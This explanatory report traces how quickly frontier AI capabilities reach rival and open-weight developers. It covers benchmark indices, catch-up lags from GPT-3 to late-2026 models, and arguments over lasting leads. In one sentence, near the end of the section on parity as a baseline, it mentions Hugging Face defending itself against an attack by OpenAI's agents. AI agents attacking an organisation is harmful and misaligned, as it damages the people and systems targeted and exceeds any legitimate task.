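# How fast frontier AI capabilities spread to other developers, and what counts as a frontier model

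## What a frontier model is and what it means for its capabilities to spread

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model whose capabilities are at or near the highest level any model has reached at a given date. In practice the term refers to large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write prose and code, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks with software tools. When one developer releases a model that does something no earlier model could, others usually match it some months later. The length of that delay matters to governments, which want to know how long only a few developers will have a dangerous capability, and to investors, who are funding a lead that may be temporary.

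### How developers train and release a model

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set these numbers in two broad stages. During pre-training, a program feeds the model trillions of short fragments of text (tokens), compares each prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Post-training turns the result into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it attempt problems, such as programming tasks that can be checked automatically, and reinforces whatever led to success. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another developer's model, a method called distillation, which is one way a latecomer may save time.

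Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute by multiplying the number of parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion such parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in skill because their data and methods differ. Some laws still define frontier models by compute because a developer can calculate it before testing the model.

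After training, the developer decides who gets the model. A closed model runs only on the developer's own machines or those of chosen partners, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it. Access to some closed models is more restricted than to others. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 9 November 2026 as the release date for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Any paying subscriber can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, but organisations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

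An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded, and a skilled user can train it further, including in ways that remove its safeguards. But someone who downloads a model may not have the hardware to run it. One version of Qwen3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, placed it fourth among open-weight models in September 2026. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

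Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, so "the frontier" normally means the best publicly released model. The true state of the art may be more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) cautions that developers may have reached the scores in its figures earlier with models they kept private.

### Benchmarks, and why researchers combine them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Most benchmarks are public. In a hidden test, the owner keeps the questions private so that developers cannot easily train on them.

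A single benchmark can only compare models within a limited range of ability. If the test is too hard, every model scores near zero. Once models have mastered it, they all score near 100%, which is called saturation. Saturation makes it hard to compare models over long periods, because a test that distinguished the best models one year may be useless two years later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

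The method assumes that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, a model at 160 would score 88%, and a model at 170 would score 98%. From 170 to 180 the score rises by less than two percentage points, so the benchmark has saturated and a harder one is needed. When the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder, and the program uses these overlaps to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares the procedure to item response theory, a statistical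 method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together from right and wrong answers.

Epoch AI set the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Equal steps are meant to represent equal advances, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and existing scores can change slightly as Epoch adds new results to the fit.

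Agreement between benchmarks suggests that it is mostly reasonable to combine so many skills into one number. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. Still, a model's relative strength can vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then led the ECI with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In mathematics, Astra performed like a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering, it performed like a model with a score of 164, while Fable 5.1 performed like one with 167. Which model a rival had to match to reach the frontier therefore depended on the subject.

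A second weakness of the index is that developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes their models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

### Two senses of "frontier"

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said, "The frontier changed hands again this week." The frontier in this sense is a place in a ranking, which a model can lose without getting worse if another developer releases a better one. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, still has an ECI of 156, but by September the top score was ten points higher.

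"Frontier" can also mean everything above a fixed line. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026) reported that the frontier had grown from two developers to six in six weeks. It counted developers with a model scoring 51 or above on the Intelligence Index. Z AI, a Chinese company, came "onto the frontier" with a score of exactly 51, when the leader had 60. A developer that crosses a fixed line stays over it, so the list can only grow. Legal thresholds for training compute are also fixed lines, although they measure the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities.

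A model can be frontier in one sense but not the other. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, scores as well as Claude Fable 5, which was the best public model when it was released in June. Ergo is therefore a frontier model if the threshold is Fable 5's level of capability, but not if the standard is its rank among models in December.

A fixed threshold also needs fixed tests, and Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. Fable 5 scored 60 in July and 50 on the September version, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 59 to 47. These were the two strongest models in July, yet neither scored above 50 on the September version, even though the models themselves had not changed. Any claim that a certain number of developers have "reached the frontier" should therefore include a date, the set of tests and a version number.

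### Three things people mean by "spread"

Capabilities spread when a second developer, the follower, reaches a level that another developer has already reached. The follower's model has parity with the earlier one if it scores as well on a named set of tests, and the lag is the time between the two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached parity with Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November 2026, after a lag that Raschka puts at 64 days. The score gap is the difference in points between the leader's and the follower's best models on the same day. A follower with a lag of two months may still be many points behind if the leader has just released a much better model.

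Followers can also be closed rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra matched Fable on the ECI. Training a model of that size takes longer than eight days, so the two companies must have been working towards the same level in parallel. A short lag between release dates is therefore weak evidence that the later developer learned anything from the earlier one.

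Breadth of diffusion is the number of separate developers that have reached a given level. It can stay flat for a long time, even when the fastest follower is close behind, and then jump. Artificial Analysis found that one or two developers at a time held the top of its index for most of the period since late 2022. Then, in the summer of 2026, Z AI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot AI joined Anthropic and OpenAI above its threshold within about five weeks. Google was not among the six, but by November it had taken the lead and lost it.

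People also say that a capability has spread when it becomes cheap or free to use. In July 2026 the cheapest model scoring 51 on the Intelligence Index was Z AI's GLM-5.2, at $0.32 per task. About a week later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna offered the same score for $0.21. That cut the price by a third but didn't increase the number of developers with a model at that level, because OpenAI already had one. Capabilities spread furthest in this sense when people can run the model on equipment they own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

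This last kind of spread is often the one that matters most for safety. Researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. If a second company develops a model with a dangerous capability but gives access only to vetted users, the buffer may shrink very little. An open-weight release of an equally capable model can end the buffer, because anyone with enough hardware can run it.

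### The frontier in early December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a companion to the Intelligence Index designed for comparisons over time, with a score of 368. Mythos 5.2 is Fable with fewer safeguards, so it doesn't need a separate entry in a comparison of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Raschka, who took these readings, counts each lag up to the current day, so Kimi's had grown from 64 days at its release.

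OpenAI and Google are Anthropic's nearest closed rivals. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place, and Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic leads narrowly, and only when Fable 5.2 runs at its maximum effort setting, which uses the most computation per answer. One setting lower, thezvi observed, it ties with its competitors at 62. No newer model had displaced these by the first week of December, when thezvi still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

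Other tests put other models first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but judged it poor at software engineering. Rankings also only compare models with one another. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

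### What is in dispute

Observers disagree about how far other developers lag behind the frontier. Some think frontier capabilities reach other developers within a few months, so a serious developer must at least match the best model from a few months earlier. Others think the leaders keep a lasting advantage, which public benchmarks understate. They disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier on general capability since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

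Whether a developer becomes a frontier developer by matching an earlier frontier model depends on how the frontier is defined. If the frontier is a fixed level of capability, the developer qualifies once it builds a model at that level. If the frontier is a place near the top of the ranking, the developer usually still falls short, because the leaders have improved their models in the meantime. Where a law defines the frontier by training compute, a model's score doesn't determine whether its developer qualifies.

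## The view that frontier capabilities spread within months and parity becomes a baseline

Many analysts and investors think that a developer has a new capability to itself for a few months at most, after which every serious competitor has to offer it too. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, found "no clear capability moats", meaning no advantages that rivals can't copy, and concluded that "what is frontier today is table stakes tomorrow." The venture investor Tunguz wrote, "Frontier models don't stay frontier for long."

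Some economists go further and expect models to become a commodity, a product that buyers choose on price because suppliers' versions are equally good. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong considered a claim that the top model's lead over other models had shrunk from 26% to 6% on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He argued that if the claim was right, the market is no longer winner-take-all. But the index has no natural zero, so a percentage lead depends on how Epoch AI set the scale. This makes the percentages poor evidence for his conclusion, and the record of past catch-ups is better evidence.

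### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traced who built similar models and when. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 deliberately and share the result, which took 23 months. In May 2022 it let approved researchers download its model, OPT-175B. Cottier counted a replication as successful if its performance was within 2% of the original's. OPT-175B only just qualified, with accuracy about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks.

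The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates are compared. The seven-month figure runs from GPT-3's publication to Gopher's development, which was still private. Comparing publication dates gives 19 months, because DeepMind did not publish its Gopher paper until December 2021. Comparing development dates probably gives about 11 months, because OpenAI had also held GPT-3 back, for about four months by Cottier's estimate.

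Few organisations could build a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, alone or with academic or state partners, had built a publicly known model like it. But the cost was falling quickly. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and, two years later, cost Meta $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimated totals were $49 million and $6 million. Meta's newer chips were up to six times more efficient, and it could use published methods and free software that hadn't existed when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

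GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, went unmatched for the rest of that year. Then, in early 2024, four companies came close within four weeks. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) listed Google's Gemini 1.5 (15 February), Mistral Large from the French company Mistral (26 February), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (4 March) and Inflection-2.5 from the start-up Inflection (7 March). Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, relied on published benchmarks and heavy users' impressions. He called all four models contenders, but not all of them clear winners. Epoch AI's later scores fit his caution, with Claude 3 Opus at an ECI of 126.9, just above the original GPT-4's 125.8, and Mistral Large at 120.9.

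None of the four was open-weight. RedMonk measured how long open models took to match GPT-4 on individual tests. Alibaba's Qwen took 18 months on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Meta's Llama took 13 months on tests of programming and mathematics. Matching GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, took between two and seven months on the same tests. On harder tests, the Chinese company MiniMax matched Claude Opus 4.6 at fixing real software bugs after one month, and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, matched it on graduate-level science questions after three. Lags on a single test are weak evidence of general parity, particularly since developers report most of these scores themselves, a problem RedMonk acknowledges. Even so, the lags were shorter for each successive model.

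### Two dates for matching o1

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, one trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 17 December. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with open weights on 20 January 2025, and an improved version, R1-0528, on 28 May.

People disagree about which version of R1 caught up with o1, partly because o1 also had two versions. Epoch AI gives o1-preview an ECI of 135.9 and the full o1 142.7. The January version of R1 scored 139.7, well above o1-preview four months after its release but three points below the full o1. The May version scored 142.0, less than a point below the full o1 and well within the margin of error.

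*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at 8.5 months, counting from the release of o1-preview to the May version of DeepSeek's R1, which it treats as the match for o1. The paper comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. On the team's own reasoning tests, January's R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. That was probably the full o1, released three months after the preview, because January's R1 beats the preview on the ECI. Counting from the full o1's release, DeepSeek took a little over five months to match it.

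The claim that parity came in January rests on narrower evidence. RedMonk found that R1 outscored every other model in its sample, open or closed, on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. But Google's Gemini made a large jump on the same test a few months later, and open models took almost a year to close that gap, so any parity reached in January did not last.

### Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and the comparison by era

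By late 2025 developers were competing mainly on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues date this period from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and write that most experts consider it the first reliable agent. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 outscored it on tests 4.8 months later, on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model, Z AI's GLM-5.2, took six months to pass it.

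Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each because benchmarks saturate. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, so no single set of tests would suit all the years. In each era, they set the best result on each test to 100, scale the other results to match, and average them with equal weight.

| Era | Examples of tests | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time to match |
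|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | school mathematics, short programs, trivia | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | about 17 months, if the times halve as they report |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | competition mathematics, expert-level questions | o1 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, 2025 onwards | software engineering, web research, work at a command line | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

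The starting gap also shrank between the first two eras. Meta's Llama-2-70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. Cloutier and colleagues conclude from this that open models need about half as long to catch up in each new era.

The halving is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on which models are paired. In the first era, Meta had a match sooner. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, has an ECI of 122.5, against 118.0 for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second figure falls to about five months if the count starts from the full o1. The third rises if the count starts when any model first reached that level of general capability, because GPT-5 had an ECI of 150.0 in August 2025, slightly above Opus 4.5's 149.6, and Kimi K2.6 came more than eight months after GPT-5. With those changes, the times no longer halve from one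 era to the next. They are still well under the 23 months that Meta needed to match GPT-3, and "within months" fairly describes every catch-up since o1.

Release dates also leave out the time a developer spends testing a finished model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of up to 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. They use the comparison to argue that longer safety testing can't explain the recent short lags, since such delays are not new. OpenAI's true lead with GPT-4 may also have been about seven months longer than release dates indicate, unless its rivals had unreleased finished models too.

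They think the latest followers are also more useful than the earlier ones. They write that almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. They say their own staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

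### How many developers reach a given level

Parity becomes a baseline only when many developers reach the same level, as they did with GPT-4. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The 18 included OpenAI itself, Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Princeton University. Willison wrote that beating GPT-4 was "a huge deal" in 2023 but an achievement that "isn't even particularly notable" by the end of 2024.

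Votes on everyday questions are an easier test than hard problems in science or programming, and fewer developers matched GPT-4 on the ECI. No developer besides OpenAI had reached GPT-4's ECI score by the end of 2023, but at least eight had passed it a year later: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

GPT-5's level spread faster. By June 2026 at least seven other developers had a model with an ECI above 150, according to Epoch AI's scores.

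| Developer | Model above GPT-5's level | Release date | ECI | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 6.0 |
| xAI (also called SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 154.3 | 6.4 |
| Z AI | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.7 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 8.0 |
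| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | 9.4 |

It took about 21 months for seven developers to pass GPT-4 on this index, and just over nine for seven to pass GPT-5. The exact order means little, since each score has a margin of error of several points. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7, a fraction of a point too low for the table.

### Turnover at the top

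Developers of closed models catch up with one another even faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but that is a count of models, several of which replaced a model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for more than six months without a break. From June 2025 it led again for about five months with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI also treats any increase, however small, as a new lead, so GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 with a gain of half a point.

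The scores of rival models released close together are better evidence of quick matching. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which have ECI scores of 155.6 and 155.9. In June, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 47 days old. As with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the companies had evidently been working in parallel, so no single developer could keep the new level to itself for long.

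### Cheaper access and consumer hardware

The price of a given level of capability falls even when no new developer reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combined price and benchmark data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The paper attributes the decline to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

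OpenAI's own price list shows the same pattern. According to Willison, the company charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in December 2023. A year later it charged the same for o1, its best and most expensive model, but the previous year's level of capability had become far cheaper, with GPT-4o at $2.50 and GPT-4o mini at $0.15. Open models don't always save much more. In July 2026 Tunguz found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

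Some people don't need to pay a developer at all, because they can run capable models on their own devices. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, Willison ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which he considered as good as GPT-4, on a laptop he had bought in 2023. He had expected to need a server with graphics processors costing $40,000 or more each. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. According to a copy of Epoch's page on the Longterm Wiki, the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Tunguz estimates a delay of three to four months for a laptop, which looks optimistic next to Epoch's figure. He also reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running on a phone, matched GPT-4o after 23 months, but the test was HumanEval,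 a set of short programming problems that leading models had mostly solved by then.

Epoch AI concludes from the hardware figures that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. If a developer stopped improving its best model, customers could run an equally capable one at home within about a year.

### What its holders conclude about parity

On this view, matching an earlier frontier model shows that a developer is competent and has the chips, data and engineers to build what others have already built. It doesn't show that the developer can lead, because by then several rivals have usually matched that model too and a better one exists. Willison still celebrated whenever a new organisation passed GPT-4, but he no longer thought it remarkable. Tunguz describes a repeating cycle in which closed models move ahead, open ones catch up and the whole market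 speeds up.

People who accept this history don't all expect the leaders to lose their profits. Cloutier and colleagues think a gap opens again at the start of each era, when one laboratory finds a new way to improve models, and they call their projection less gloomy for frontier developers than readers might expect. By contrast, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said in August 2026 that "The capability race is nearly settled", citing an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, sees a benefit for defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents, and he says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

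### The objection that few followers are close

Critics can accept every date above and still object that only a few developers are near the top at any moment. In June 2026 the best ECI score was 161.3, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had models within five points of it. Google, the next closest, was six points behind. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI estimates that the four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 amounts to eight points on average.

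Much of this is compatible with the view, which claims only that developers will reach the frontier level within months, as a developer seven months behind does. The word "baseline" is harder to defend, because some developers stop keeping up. Mistral and Microsoft had both passed GPT-4's level by the end of 2024, but neither appears to have passed GPT-5's by June 2026. Inflection stopped competing within weeks of nearly matching GPT-4, when Microsoft in effect acquired it. If "serious developer" just means one that has kept up, then parity is a baseline by definition. A more useful claim is that roughly seven or eight well-funded companies now reach a given frontier level within a year.

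That may be enough for the economic argument, which doesn't need many developers. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, as Fireworks does, and the sellers then compete on price. But they are selling a level of capability that the leaders reached some months earlier. A customer who needed the best available model in June 2026 still had only two companies to choose from.

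## The view that the leaders keep a lasting lead

Those who think the leaders keep a lasting advantage argue that by the time a follower matches a model, the model's developer usually has a better one on sale, and may have a still better one that outsiders can't use. They also point out that customers spend most of their money on the leaders' models, even though cheaper ones are only months behind. They rarely dispute the dates on which followers matched GPT-4, o1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

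### A constant lag is a constant lead

Suppose the frontier rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Suppose also that a follower is always six months behind.

| Months from start | Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 142.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 157.5 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 165 | 157.5 | 7.5 |
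| 24 | 180 | 172.5 | 7.5 |

Every six months, the follower can truthfully announce that it has matched the leading model of six months earlier, yet still be 7.5 points behind. The score gap is the frontier's rate of improvement multiplied by the lag, so it shrinks only if the lag shortens or the frontier slows down. To draw level within two years, the follower would have to gain 18.75 points a year, a quarter more than the leader's 15.

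When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate a six-month lag would amount to 3 points, compared with 7 at 14 points a year. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* uses time horizons to explain why a gap in months matters. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In software engineering, time horizons double about every four months, so a model six months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long.

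Epoch AI's measurements of open-weight models fit a roughly constant lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at three months, or about 7 points. By May 2026 Epoch AI had it at four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (A steady rise of 15 points a year would make four months worth 5 points, but real models arrive in jumps, so the averages needn't match the formula.)

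Catch-up times have shortened in recent eras, but the leading developers have also released models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that these developers released a model every 213 days on average in the early scaling era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. Dividing the catch-up times of about 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months by those intervals gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. Measured in releases, followers are no closer to the leaders than they were in the early scaling era, although each new model may now be a smaller step.

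All of this depends on the lag staying constant, and some evidence suggests that it is shrinking. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found the leading Chinese open-weight models comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. For most of 2025 the institute's estimate was six to ten months. If the frontier rises 15 points a year, the midpoints of those ranges imply that the score gap fell from 10 points to about 7.

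The most serious counterexample is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which arrived in July 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, with benchmark results close to theirs. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. In April, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. scaling01 didn't think the benchmark results settled the matter. If they were sound, the best follower was only weeks behind for a time, and the assumption of a constant six-month lead was wrong. Moonshot has not closed the gap for good, since by Raschka's count its later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December.

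### Amodei's argument about DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 caused a panic about whether American AI companies had any advantage, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Within about a week, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had reached an expected point on a falling cost curve. He had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he set out the arithmetic so that others could check it.

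Amodei started from the premise that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips lower the cost of each level. A discovery that doubles efficiency, for example, would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million. He guessed that all these improvements together cut the cost of a given level to about a quarter each year.

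Amodei applied this to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. On the normal trend, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, which Amodei counted as another factor of two on the cost curve. He concluded that a training cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal". He said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3's reported cost of about $5.6 million was five to nine times lower, a range that includes his estimate.

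According to Amodei, DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" for a good deal less money. He expected American companies to make the same savings and spend them on better models, since a more capable model is worth so much to its developer. On this account, the falling cost of a given level of capability lets other developers catch up cheaply and also lets the leaders keep their lead.

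Amodei explained R1 differently, because it had come so close to o1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, was so new that nobody had spent much on it. Raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, he said, so any company with a strong base model could afford to compete. He called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would end quickly as the leaders raised their spending on the method to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

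### Replies, and DeepSeek's later record

Willison had read V3's cost very differently, writing that a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had used 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which looked like the weaker model and was only five months older. An elevenfold reduction in chip time over five months is much faster than Amodei's trend. But Meta may have trained inefficiently, and Sonnet is the better comparison for a claim about the frontier.

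The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total and another $944 million on operating costs. This estimate supports Amodei's point that the company's total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's, and it weakens any suggestion that a small team could do what DeepSeek did.

Another reply accepts the cost curve but is more troubling for Anthropic. The freelance journalist Lovely thought Amodei might have "divulged a big secret" with worrying implications for AI companies. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold in a year, a company that spends heavily to get there first has little time to earn the money back before followers with lower costs cut into its margins. The company could therefore make a poor return even if it always stayed ahead.

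The results of DeepSeek's next models mostly supported Amodei's view. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from about the end of 2025, except for o1's score, which comes from a later edition.

| DeepSeek model | Release date | ECI | Best public model then | ECI | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 3.4 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9.4 |

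The gap nearly tripled in under a year. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but a widening gap is what one would expect if January 2025 was an unusually easy time to catch up. V4 Pro, from 2026, scored just below GPT-5, and by June it was more than 11 points below the best public model.

Amodei was also right that American companies could match DeepSeek's efficiency. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored almost the same as R1 (139.6) and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used similar training compute.

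His crossover prediction was less accurate for followers in general. He wrote that it would "rapidly cease to be true" that several companies could produce good reasoning models. By June 2026, seven developers besides OpenAI had passed GPT-5's level, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek had fallen back, but in July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer to the top than DeepSeek's V4 Pro had.

### The compute behind the Chinese lag

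A single company's lag can mislead, so the lag for Chinese models as a group is more useful. Epoch AI puts its average at seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, or about 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, so the gap at the end of the period was close to the average.

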